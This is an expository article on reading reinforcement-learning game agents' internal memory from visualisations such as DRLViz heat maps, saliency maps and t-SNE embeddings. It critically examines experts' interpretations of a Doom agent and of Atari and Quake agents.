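# Reading a game-playing agent's internal representations from visualisations

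## Game agents, their hidden state and the records of their play

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward and penalty, without showing it worked examples. Programs trained this way play video games, board games and mazes, in some cases better than people do. What they have learned is stored in the weights of a neural network, often a million numbers or more, which nobody can read as rules. Researchers therefore visualise how such a program behaves and the values inside it while it plays, and try to infer what it keeps track of. They may ask, for example, whether the program has a record of a door it passed two hundred steps ago or only behaves as if it had. A picture rarely settles such a question, and much of the work is testing what the pictures suggest.

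### How a game agent works

An agent is a program that plays a game. At each time step it receives an observation, usually the image on the screen, and picks an action such as "left" or "forward". The game then advances and returns a reward, a number that might be positive for collecting an item and negative for hitting a wall. Most steps bring little or no reward. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and it ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

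The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent has observed into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward the policy obtains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, defines the aim as maximising the expected sum of rewards. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is just below one. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of the discounted reward still to come. Some compute one estimate per action and take the action with the highest estimate.

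A reward does not always reflect the action just before it. When a car hits a wall, the mistake may have come several steps earlier, so an analyst who wants to explain one decision usually has to look at a stretch of play.

### One step, from pixels to action

Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *DRLViz*, set out the computation for an agent that gathers items in the shooter game Doom. (DRLViz is their tool for inspecting agents with memory.) The screen image measures 112 by 64 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 21,504 numbers. Three convolutional layers slide small learned filters across the image and record where each pattern turns up; this leaves 32 grids of 10 by 4, which a further layer condenses into a list of features. A recurrent unit then combines the features xₜ with the hidden state from the previous step:

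hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The hidden state hₜ is a vector of 128 numbers, the only thing the network carries from one step to the next. The last layer turns it into five scores, one per action, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. During training the agent sometimes takes a less probable action to explore, but afterwards it always takes the most probable one.

In this design the image can affect the action only through the hidden state, so the state's 128 numbers are an obvious place to look, but they also mix memory with present perception. An element (one of the 128 numbers, followed over time) may change simply because something has come on screen.

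The recurrent unit here is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It updates each element by a weighted average:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate value

The network computes the candidate from the current features and the previous hidden state, and its value lies between −1 and 1. The weight z, called the update gate, lies between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes it for every element at every step. If z stays at 0.01 for fifty steps, about 60 per cent of the old value survives. If z jumps to nearly 1, almost none of the old value survives. An element can therefore hold a value for a long time and then drop it in a single step, which would suit a record that a door is still locked. However, the formula does not assign any element to a particular fact.

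### Why memory helps

For some games an agent doesn't need a hidden state, because the current screen shows everything that matters. In partially observable games, the screen leaves out some of that information. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, give the example of Pong, where a single screen shows the ball's position but not its direction. The deep Q-network, a well-known game agent of the time, took the last four screens as input, which was enough to work out the ball's velocity but left out anything that had happened earlier.

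Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of that network with a recurrent layer and fed it one screen at a time. They also made Pong harder by blanking each screen with probability one half, so that the agent had to keep track of the ball's position and speed while the screen was blank. The recurrent agent still played well. To find out what its recurrent units did, they found the screen sequences that activated individual units most strongly. One unit responded when the agent missed the ball, and others responded when the ball bounced off a paddle or a wall. On nine ordinary Atari games, where four screens suffice, the recurrent agent did roughly as well as the original on average, so the benefit of memory seems to depend on whether the input leaves out information the agent needs.

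The Doom agent's image covers only the 90 degrees in front of it. Once the agent turns away from an item, only the hidden state could still hold the item's location.

### Why look inside

Watching an agent play often fails to show what it has learned, because two agents can play alike for different reasons. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right would take much the same route there and earn the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, their agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

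Many changes to a level would not have exposed this kind of difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers a maze with keys and chests, where the training reward is for chests only, and compares that goal with a proxy that also rewards keys. On most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals produce similar play, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, pursuing the proxy usually leads to long detours. A behavioural test therefore depends on somebody thinking of the right level to build, and examining the inside of the network is one way to get ideas for such levels. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that networks with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, one sound and another a brittle shortcut.

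### What analysts record and what they draw

Jaunet and colleagues ran their trained agent through 20 episodes and saved its input image, action probabilities and hidden state at each step. They also saved the agent's position, orientation and health and the items in view from the game. The agent receives only pixels, so the analyst can use these game records to check interpretations of its hidden state. Each episode took up about 30 megabytes.

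A trajectory plot draws the agent's positions as a line on a map of the level, which makes detours and repeat visits to the same dead end easy to see. An action chart shows the action probabilities, usually as stacked bands with one colour per action. A long block of one colour means the agent kept favouring the same move, and bands of similar width mean no action was clearly ahead. A replay shows the saved images as a video, often with the other values alongside, so an analyst can check what was on screen when a value jumped.

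The hidden state is harder to draw. In a heat map, each column is a time step, each row is an element, and colour shows the element's value. A 525-step episode of the Doom agent fills 67,200 cells. Analysts look for a row that changes colour at some event and stays that way, because that element may be a flag, which records a yes-or-no fact.

An embedding map plots each hidden state as a point in two dimensions, with similar states close together, and the clusters may match phases of play. Joining the points in time order produces a path. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, drew such paths for agents that faced the same maze or game level repeatedly and kept their memory between attempts. Once the agents had settled into a routine, the paths closed into loops.

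A saliency map colours each part of the game screen by how strongly it affects the agent's output. Researchers calculate this effect in several ways. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists five visual toolkits for analysing agents, including DRLViz.

### Correlated, encoded, used

In an invented example, an agent with a narrow field of view passes a locked door early in a maze episode. It later finds a key out of sight of the door, then walks back to open the door. In the heat map, element 41 turns from blue to orange when the door comes into view and stays orange until the door opens. Saying that the agent remembered the door conflates claims about its behaviour, what its hidden state contains and what causes its action.

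The claim that the agent turns back more often when it has passed a door describes a correlation, which the layout of the maze could also explain. If keys tend to lie in dead ends, any agent must turn round after picking one up, and the only corridor may lead past the door. A single trajectory plot cannot separate these explanations, but many episodes can if they include levels where the way back forks and levels where the agent reaches the key without having passed the door. If the agent takes the branch towards the door equally often whether or not it has passed the door, having seen it earlier does not affect the choice. An episode chosen because it is striking is even weaker evidence. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* that saliency pictures of single trajectories may suffer from selection bias, and the warning also applies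 to replays and trajectory plots.

Even if the correlation holds up, element 41 might depend on the step number rather than on whether the agent has seen the door. If the door usually comes into view around step 40, an element that flips at step 40 produces the same orange stripe. Analysts can distinguish the two by comparing episodes at the same step and position, some in which the agent has already seen the door and some in which it hasn't. The information about the door may also be spread across many elements, so that no single row shows it. Analysts therefore use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the game from the agent's activations. If a probe can tell the matched episodes apart, including episodes held back from its training, the activations encode the fact.

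That result is weaker than it sounds, because untrained recurrent units can apparently preserve traces of the past too. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) kept their agents' recurrent units frozen at random starting values and trained only the layers around them. In one task, the agent received a one-bit cue at the first step and had to report it at the end. Agents with frozen GRUs succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps, as did agents with trained ones. With linear recurrent units instead, the limit was 256 steps when frozen and 512 when trained. Anyone who claims that the memory stores the door because of training should therefore try the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

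An agent's memory may also contain information that the agent never uses. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), researchers took the final memory of an agent that navigates without vision and gave it to a second agent with the same architecture, in an environment that neither had encountered in training. The second agent found shortcuts, and its path came within 15 per cent of the shortest possible. The memory therefore held spatial information about the environment, but this result doesn't show whether the first agent used that information to navigate.

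For element 41, the most important question is whether the agent uses the information about the door. The network may encode the door even though the layer that computes the actions gives it no weight. Perhaps a key symbol appears on screen after the pick-up, and the agent has learned to respond to it by following the left-hand wall, which happens to lead past doors. A probe cannot rule this out because, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe separately from the network, which only supplies it with data. An intervention can rule it out. This is a deliberate change to the game or the network that tests whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. At the moment of the pick-up, the analyst could overwrite the elements that encode the door with values from a matched episode in which no door had come into view. If the agent then explores onwards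 instead of turning back, and otherwise walks as competently as before, it uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied similar reasoning to language models, removing properties such as part of speech from their internal states, and found that high probe accuracy did not guarantee that a model used the property for its predictions.

Failed interventions are hard to interpret. If the agent still turns back after the edit, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same action by another route, so Barez and colleagues caution against concluding that the network doesn't use the information. If the agent starts bumping into walls, the edit may have damaged the network. A random edit of the same size gives a useful comparison.

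A language model provides a real case similar to the invented one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model walk through a text map with a key, a locked door and a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes recovered with 100 per cent accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open, in situations the probes had not been trained on. Each prompt contained the full map and stated whether the agent had the key, so the model did not need to remember this information. Three illustrative failures are more revealing. In each, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, but correctly reported that the wall was there when asked separately.

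The researchers also tried to steer the model by editing its activations near the end of its reasoning, where another readout could predict how settled the choice of action was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing the whole state over the last 12 reasoning tokens with one from a different decision redirected the action in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that these edits do not reliably control the action. Because the edits targeted the choice of move rather than the key or the door, it is still unknown whether the model used the information the probes found about either object.

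## Three experts read the memory of a Doom-playing agent

Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) described an early version of DRLViz in *RLMViz* and noted that the experts they worked with tried to understand their agents' decisions only by generating videos of the agents. Jaunet's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics* (2022), adds that some experts also printed out the network's internal values, sometimes only for steps with an item in view, and looked for unusual numbers. DRLViz puts the same material on one screen. The account of how three experts used it is detailed enough for a reader to trace each claim about the agent's memory to the picture that prompted it and consider what else the picture could mean.

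### Four items in a fixed order

The agent's task comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019). In a small Doom maze, the agent must collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a soul-sphere (a blue ball), in that order. The walls, items and starting point change between episodes. The agent receives a reward of 0.5 for each correct item. It loses 0.25 for a wrong item, which also ends the episode, and 0.0001 for every step. It has 525 steps and sees only the 90 degrees in front of it.

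Beeching and colleagues meant the task to test whether an agent can explore efficiently, learn the order, and store where items are so that it can fetch them when their turn comes. An agent that passes the health pack while looking for the green armour would benefit from remembering where it was. But the task can be done with much less memory. Progress has only four stages (no items collected, one, two or three), so two yes-or-no elements are enough to record it. An agent that remembered only its progress could search for each item from scratch.

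Beeching and colleagues trained agents that, with four items, scored 0.910 on the training mazes and 0.861 on new ones, which the researchers judged close to the best possible. With eight items, the score on new mazes fell to 0.083. Those agents learned from 200 million observations, while Jaunet gives 5 million frames for the agent in DRLViz, so the agent the experts inspected may have been weaker.

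### The linked views

The main view is a heat map of the agent's 128 hidden elements over the episode, with blue for negative values, orange for positive ones and grey for values near zero. The action chart sits below it on the same time axis, along with several rows of facts that the tool computes from the game's records, such as whether an item is in view and at what angle. The rest of the screen shows the replay, the trajectory plot and an embedding map. A single slider sets the time in all of these views. The analyst can draw a box around part of the trajectory or circle a cluster of dots on the embedding map, and the heat map then keeps only the corresponding steps. The analyst can also drag a row of game facts onto the heat map to look for elements that change with it.

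The network puts its elements in no meaningful order, so DRLViz can sort them. Writing h(t, i) for the value of element i at step t, the main criteria are:

| Criterion | Score of element i | Elements at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | sum over t of \|h(t, i)\| | far from zero for much of the time |
| Change | sum over t of \|h(t+1, i) − h(t, i)\| | moving a lot from step to step |
| Stable | 1 ÷ change | hardly moving |
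| Similar | \|average inside a chosen interval − average outside it\| | different during the interval |

The choice of criterion matters a good deal when looking for flags. Suppose one element stays at 0 for fifty steps, then jumps to 0.9 and stays there for another fifty, while a second alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 at every step. The first looks like a flag, but its change score is only 0.9, against 19.8 for the second. Sorting by "stable" ranks the flag above the flickering element, but ranks an element that never leaves zero above both. The "similar" criterion picks out the flag, provided the analyst has already chosen the second half of the episode as the interval.

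Sorting by activation also assumes that large values matter more. Jaunet defends this assumption by arguing that modern training methods make a high activation in an unused feature very unlikely. That claim seems too strong when applied to any single decision. An element at 0.9 with an output weight of 0.01 adds 0.009 to an action's score, while an element at 0.2 with a weight of 2 adds 0.4.

### A score for indecision

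One of the computed rows, "ambiguity", is supposed to show how unsure the agent is about its next action. Jaunet and colleagues define it as

ambiguity = 1 − V,

where V is the variance of the action probabilities, and they describe the scale as running from 0 (confident) to 1 (indecisive). The agent has five actions, so the average probability is always 0.2. If the network gives one action a probability of 1 and the others 0, then

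V = (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) ÷ 5 = 0.16.

No other set of five probabilities has a larger variance, so an agent that is completely certain still scores 0.84, and all scores fall between 0.84 and 1. An even split between two actions scores 0.94, which looks like near-total indecision on a scale from 0 to 1, although three of the five actions have zero probability. The minimum score also depends on the number of actions. The data format that Jaunet and colleagues published with the code allows for eight, which raises the minimum to about 0.89. Dividing V by its maximum before subtracting it from 1 would fix both problems.

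Changes in ambiguity within one agent's episode are still informative. Jaunet and colleagues noticed that ambiguity and variation in the agent's orientation were both high when it faced a dead end, and suggested that the agent was hesitating. However, an agent at the end of a corridor can turn round to the left or the right with much the same result, so the network might split its probabilities evenly because both actions are good. The ambiguity score is the same whether the two most probable actions lead to the same place or to opposite ends of the maze.

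### The sessions

Jaunet and colleagues recruited three researchers from two laboratories, all experienced in building such agents. Each watched a ten-minute demonstration on a simpler Doom task, then explored the four-item agent for 35 minutes, with 20 recorded episodes to choose from. They thought aloud as they worked, filled in a questionnaire and discussed the tool afterwards.

Expert 1 had designed both the agent and the task, and was the main collaborator in designing DRLViz. Jaunet acknowledges that experts who helped design a tool cannot show how a newcomer would adapt to it. Expert 1's involvement also has advantages for the claims about memory, because he knew what the agent's designers had wanted it to learn.

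### A dead end visited twice

In the action chart, Expert 1 noticed a block of a single colour lasting almost 15 steps, during which the agent only turned right. He replayed those steps and found the agent in a dead end, turning by up to 180 degrees. One action turns this kind of agent by at most 15 degrees, so a half-turn takes at least 12 steps and appears in the chart as a long block of "right". The episode contained a second such block, and the trajectory plot showed that both occurred in the same dead end.

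Expert 1 concluded that the agent's memory did not encode the dead end, so the agent went back there while searching for items. The two visits are hard to dispute because the chart, the replay and the plot all show them, but the inference about memory is weaker. The hidden state may have held the dead end all along without the final layer using it, or held it for a while and lost it before the second visit. The trajectory looks the same in each case, but a probe applied just before the agent turned back into the corridor could show whether the information was still there.

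The agent had something to gain from remembering, so a lack of incentive probably does not explain the return. A 40-step detour incurs only 0.004 in direct penalties, but with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, it lowers the present value of the next item by about a third.

Expert 1 also wondered whether an agent that gets close to the best policy meets fewer dead ends in training and so forgets how to escape them. This would be a different kind of forgetting, because it would happen in the network's weights over the course of training. The agent escaped both times it reached a dead end in this episode, but one episode is little evidence either way.

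### Two elements that changed near the health pack

Expert 1 then selected the last part of an episode, from one step after the agent picked up the health pack until it reached the soul-sphere, and sorted the elements by change. While replaying the interval, he noticed two elements that stayed blue throughout and were grey for most of the rest of the episode. He called them flags and thought they recorded that the agent had collected the health pack and should now look for the soul-sphere.

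Beeching and colleagues had already used the idea of flags to describe this family of agents. In another of the agents' tasks, an object in the middle of the maze shows whether to collect red or green items. Beeching and colleagues saw a large change in the hidden state at step 21, when the object first came into view, and wrote of "boolean flags" switching on and off. Expert 1 may well have been looking for something similar.

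The timing is a problem for his reading, though. The two elements became active four steps before the agent reached the health pack, or about sixteen frames at four frames per step, and a record that the agent has collected something should not appear before it has done so. Two other readings fit the heat map at least as well. The elements might indicate that the agent is about to collect the health pack, or they might respond to a nearby health pack that has just disappeared from view, since an item on the floor may slip out of the picture as the agent comes close.

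Jaunet reports that in some cases the agent missed an item and lost sight of it, and the "collected" elements behaved as they would have after a successful pick-up. The agent may have had a false record of collecting the item, or the elements may never have recorded collection in the first place. What the agent does next would help to decide between these readings. If it misses the health pack and goes straight for the soul-sphere, which ends the episode with a penalty, it is acting as though it had the pack. If it turns back, some other part of the hidden state must encode that the pack is still missing.

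A similar thing happened with another agent, which had 512 hidden elements and had to gather health packs and avoid poison vials. Jaunet and colleagues describe an element that turned blue when this agent picked up vials, then drifted back through grey to orange. The user took it to encode the agent's health, a number the agent never receives. Once, however, the agent swerved to avoid a vial, lost sight of it and hit it anyway, but the element did not change. About 20 steps later, with little health left, the agent took another vial and died. The user inferred that the agent had registered the earlier vial as dodged.

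The first agent's elements switched without a pick-up, and the second agent's element did not switch when the agent picked up an item. In both cases the item had gone out of view at that moment. It seems quite possible that these elements follow what the agent sees as it approaches an item, which usually, but not always, coincides with collecting it.

An analyst also has many rows to choose from, so some may match an event by chance. If each of the 128 elements had a one-in-fifty chance of changing at about the right moment for unrelated reasons, two or three would do so in a typical episode. (The one-in-fifty figure is invented, and real elements are not independent of each other.) An element that changes at the health pack in episode after episode is much harder to explain by chance. Even if it did so in all of 20 episodes, its true failure rate could still be up to about 14 per cent, at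 the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### The soul-sphere that made no impression

Expert 2 worked mainly with the replay and the saliency map laid over it. In one episode, the soul-sphere, the last item on the list, came into view before the agent had collected the second item, the red armour. The saliency map did not highlight the soul-sphere, and Expert 2 saw no change in the heat map. He first thought the agent had not perceived it. Near the end of the episode, after collecting the other three items, the agent came across the soul-sphere again. This time the saliency map highlighted the area around it and the hidden state changed. "As soon as it sees it its behavior changes," he remarked. He concluded that the agent had intentionally ignored the soul-sphere until its turn came.

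A blank saliency map could mean that the agent "did not perceive" the soul-sphere or that it "intentionally ignored" it. In the first case, the convolutional layers fail to detect the soul-sphere. In the second, they detect it, but the recurrent unit, which already carries the stage of the task, keeps the detection from affecting the output. The two encounters may also have differed in ways unrelated to the stage of the task, such as how large the soul-sphere appeared or whether it was near the edge of the screen.

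Touching the soul-sphere early ends the episode, so an agent that could not perceive it would sometimes walk into it. A competent agent has to avoid any out-of-turn item on its route. The high scores of Beeching and colleagues' four-item agents suggest that they usually do this, or that items seldom lie in the way. A maze with the soul-sphere in the middle of the only direct route to the red armour would be more informative than another saliency map, because an agent that steers round the sphere has perceived it.

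Even if the heat map looks unchanged, the network could have stored the soul-sphere's position as small shifts in many memory elements.

### An element that needed several explanations

Expert 3 started from the embedding map. He circled a cluster of dots, and the heat map showed that they formed one continuous stretch of time, from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view. He thought the cluster represented the objective of finding the first item. Consecutive hidden states tend to resemble each other, so a cluster of consecutive steps is not very surprising, but it is more suggestive that the cluster ended when the green armour appeared.

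He then sorted the elements by "stable" and found one that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange for the rest of the episode. That looked like a flag for having seen the green armour. Unlike the other two experts in the episodes described so far, he went on to check the same element in other episodes, and it did not behave as a simple flag should:

| Situation | Colour of the element |
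|---|---|
| Red armour in view from the start, green not yet seen | blue |
| No armour in view at the start | grey |
| Green armour in view from the start | orange |
| Green armour collected, red armour still in view | orange |

If the element encoded only whether the agent had seen the green armour, it should look the same in the first two situations, since the agent has not seen the green armour in either. Expert 3 therefore decided that it encoded whether the agent had seen any armour. The last situation did not fit this explanation neatly either, so he added that the element also encoded whether the agent had collected the green armour.

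This is the most careful reading in the study, but it is not clear that his conclusion is right. In all four situations, the element is orange exactly when the agent has seen the green armour at some point. His first idea was right about orange and incomplete about the other colours. A simpler account than his final one, with no need for a separate record of collection, would be that the element is near zero when the agent has seen no armour, negative when it has seen only the red armour, and permanently positive once it has seen the green armour.

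The two accounts predict different results in an episode where the agent sees the green armour, loses sight of it before collecting it, and then meets the red one. If seeing the green armour fixes the element permanently, the element should stay orange. If the element depends on which armour is in view until the agent has collected the green one, it should turn blue. Each of Expert 3's revisions explained the episode he had just looked at. He could have tested his final version by stating it before he looked at the remaining recordings.

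### One item at a time

All three experts formed the same general hypothesis, that the agent had learned to solve the task one item at a time and stored which items it had collected, but not the positions of all the items it had seen. If so, the agent had found a simpler solution that avoided the spatial memory the task was supposed to require.

Jaunet warns that people interpreting a network look for reasoning that resembles their own, welcome evidence that supports their intuition and dismiss the rest as artefacts. Expert 1 reached a conclusion that went against the purpose of the task he had designed, which counts slightly in favour of the hypothesis. The three experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it might appear, because they all studied the same agent through the same tool.

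An element that Expert 2 found also counts against the strict version of the hypothesis. It became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected both the red armour and the health pack. Expert 2 interpreted it as a flag for having seen the health pack, though "seen but not yet collected" would be closer, since it switched off after the pick-up. The agent was therefore carrying information about the third item, though not necessarily its position, while it was still looking for the second. An agent that dealt with only one item at a time would have no reason to keep this information. However, the element may only happen to stay active, without the network using it.

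The poison-vial agent, too, behaved in one episode as if it remembered places. It had three health packs in view, all within eight steps, but turned left and reached others that were out of sight. The user thought it was going back for packs it had seen earlier. A left turn that led to more health packs by chance would look the same on the map, and this agent had four times as many hidden elements and a different task. Still, the episode is a reason to hesitate before saying that agents of this design don't store locations.

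If the hypothesis is right and the four-item agent stores only its progress, having passed the health pack earlier should not help it find the pack later. An analyst could test this by comparing how long the agent takes to reach health packs it has and has not seen before, when the packs are the same distance from the red armour. The recordings already contain the necessary data, but 20 episodes would leave very few matched pairs.

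*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* used a linear probe to test whether an agent's memory registered collisions, which the agent had no sensor to detect. After training, keeping only the ten most heavily weighted of the memory's 3,072 neurons still gave 96 per cent accuracy. This method provides an error rate and, unlike reading a visualisation, doesn't require anyone to judge by eye whether a row looked blue at the right moment. The result also relied on ten neurons, which suggests that looking for a single element that encodes a yes-or-no fact may be a mistake.

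### What the experts made of the tool

The experts generally liked DRLViz. Two called it easy to use, while Expert 3 felt "overwhelmed at first" but got used to it. All three rated the embedding map the most useful view, and each used it as the starting point for at least one episode. Of the written conclusions, however, only Expert 3's cluster came from the map, so its value may have been in helping the experts decide where to look.

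All three experts disliked zooming in on a few rows of the heat map because they lost sight of the elements they were interested in. The sorting criteria helped them find elements but were hard to understand. Experts 2 and 3 preferred "stable", while Expert 1 preferred "change". Expert 3 suggested sorting the elements by how they respond when something enters the field of view. This would have been a better way to test flags, because the computer would search for elements that follow a stated event, instead of the analyst finding an element first and then looking for an explanation.

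Jaunet presents the experts' findings as hints for hypotheses that researchers can then study outside DRLViz, for example with statistics. Jaunet and colleagues are less cautious on the project's web page, where they write that "we can observe" the agent ignoring the soul-sphere until it has the first three items. They don't mention that this was one expert's interpretation, so anyone who reads the page first could easily mistake a hypothesis for a result.

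An analyst who suspected that the two blue elements meant "health pack collected" could look at another episode, or use a feature Jaunet and colleagues built to switch off selected elements and record new episodes, which would show how the agent plays without them. Jaunet and colleagues report no such test of the experts' flags. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later tool that sorts the elements of a game agent's memory by several measures and lets the analyst apply perturbations interactively to find out what the elements have captured.

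## Maps and features of internal states drawn from many episodes

Most of the Doom experts' conclusions rested on one or two episodes. An embedding map can cover far more episodes, because it drops the time axis and places each recorded state near the states it resembles. If states from fifty episodes land in the same spot, whatever they share is probably not peculiar to one episode. The usual way to draw such a map is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Jaunet and colleagues also used for the Doom agent.

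### How t-SNE places the points

The analyst runs the trained agent and saves a vector of activations at every step. The procedure that van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) set out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* then turns distances between vectors into similarities. If vectors i and j are a distance dᵢⱼ apart, the similarity of j to i is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² ÷ 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² ÷ 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all vectors k other than i. The similarities for each i add up to 1. With σᵢ = 1 and three other vectors at distances 1, 2 and 5, they come to 82 per cent, 18 per cent and about five in a million, so distant vectors hardly count.

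The analyst sets a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each vector should have, and the algorithm adjusts each vector's width σᵢ separately to match it. The example above has a perplexity of about 1.6; typical settings are between 5 and 50. The algorithm then combines p(j|i) and p(i|j) into one similarity pᵢⱼ for the pair.

Next, the algorithm scatters one point per vector on a plane and gives each pair of points a similarity qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + r²), where r is their distance on the plane. It moves the points step by step to reduce

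cost = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ ÷ qᵢⱼ).

Two points attract each other if they are too far apart for their similarity and repel each other if they are too close. Because 1 ÷ (1 + r²) falls off slowly as the distance r grows, moderately different states can sit well apart instead of crowding into the middle.

The analyst adds information about the game only after this calculation, by colouring the points according to, for instance, the agent's value estimate, its chosen action or an event such as losing a life. If one colour fills a cluster, the network probably represents those situations alike.

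### What the map distorts

The penalty is large when near neighbours end up far apart on the map, but small when dissimilar states end up side by side. The map is therefore most reliable for identifying which states are close neighbours, though it still contains some errors about them.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested t-SNE on data whose structure they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the map showed them at about the same size, because σᵢ adapts to the local density. In a set of three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another, but at low perplexities all three looked equally spaced. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well with 50 points per cluster, but no setting they tried did so with 200. When they mapped 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions at perplexity 2, meaningless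 clumps appeared.

The gaps between clusters can mislead too. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. In the formula for p(j|i), the constant multiplies the top and every term of the bottom by exp(−C ÷ 2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose that states lie 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart across clusters. If C is 100, the distances become 10.05 and 10.44, and the clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same two clusters as before. Adding C preserves the order of the distances, so the map may still be right about which states are nearest while greatly exaggerating how separate the groups are.

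Bergam and colleagues also proved that no t-SNE map can show one point very far from all the others, and found in practice that outliers often disappear into ordinary clusters. A t-SNE map of a game agent's internal states could therefore hide a rare state that an analyst would want to see.

Consecutive frames of recorded play are nearly identical and usually produce nearly identical activations. At perplexity 30, the fifteen states before a given state and the fifteen after it could fill its whole neighbourhood. The map may then show stretches of single episodes as strings or islands, even if the network has no category that corresponds to them. The analyst can check for this by colouring the points by episode, since a cluster that contains states from many episodes can't be one uninterrupted stretch of play. The analyst can also keep only every fiftieth state, or redraw the map with other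 perplexities and starting positions.

### The first Atari maps

"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" (2015) includes a t-SNE map of a deep Q-network's last hidden layer for Space Invaders. The map shows states from two hours of play by the network and 30 minutes by a human, in different colours. The two sets of points have similar structure and overlap in places. The paper says this suggests that the network's representation also works for states reached by other players, and that the network's play passes through sequences of states similar to those in human play.

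The overlap is weak evidence for the first of these ideas. The same network processed both sets of screens, and similar screens tend to produce similar activations even in a network with random weights. A map of an untrained copy would have shown how much of the overlap came from training.

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, tried to read an agent's strategies from clusters of its internal states. For each of three Atari games, they recorded 120,000 states, each with 512 activations from the last hidden layer. They reduced the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then used t-SNE to produce a map. They wrote code to extract facts from the screen, such as the ball's position or the oxygen level, and coloured the map by these. Clicking on a point showed its game image.

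In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets above the wall and breaks bricks from there. Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent was digging on the left. It stayed in these clusters until the tunnel was complete, then moved to clusters that differed in where the ball was relative to the bricks. They concluded that the agent's policy was to dig the tunnel first and then keep the ball above the wall.

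Another cluster contained states in which an emulator bug had let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics and not only its pixels. But the pixels show when the ball is above the bricks, so the network may just have learned that a ball there precedes many points, with or without a tunnel.

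In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, collects divers and must surface for oxygen. The player loses a life by surfacing without a diver. The agent scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. The map of its internal states separated them by oxygen level and by whether the agent had collected a diver, but having a diver did not raise the value estimate. Even so, the agent surfaced to refuel when it had a diver, and when it had none it rose almost to the surface and kept shooting. The value estimate alone would therefore have been a poor guide to whether having a diver affected the agent's actions.

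Because these readings depended on human judgement, Zahavy and colleagues also built an automatic version. An algorithm divided the states into 15 to 25 clusters, and they counted how often play moved from each cluster to every other. Most clustering methods assume that samples are independent, but game frames are not, so theirs assigned each state to a cluster together with up to seven states on either side. They compared their model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none scored better on any of their four criteria.

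Any grouping of similar or consecutive frames should easily beat random clusters, because two of the criteria reward clusters that play rarely leaves and transitions that are easy to predict, and random clustering scatters neighbouring frames. The automatic clusters also agreed with the ones Zahavy and colleagues had found by hand, but the algorithm took the t-SNE coordinates and the value estimate as inputs, so both groupings were affected by the same map's distortions. Clusters computed from the original activations would have been a more independent check.

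### Capture the Flag: from coloured clusters to measured facts

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in the shooter game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home, and every game uses a new map. Each agent sees only its own first-person view. Its memory consists of two recurrent networks, one updated at every step and the other less often, and an external memory store.

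Jaderberg and colleagues drew a t-SNE map of the two recurrent networks' hidden states and coloured each point by the game situation. Nearby points tended to match in flag status, type of room and whether the agent was waiting to re-enter the game.

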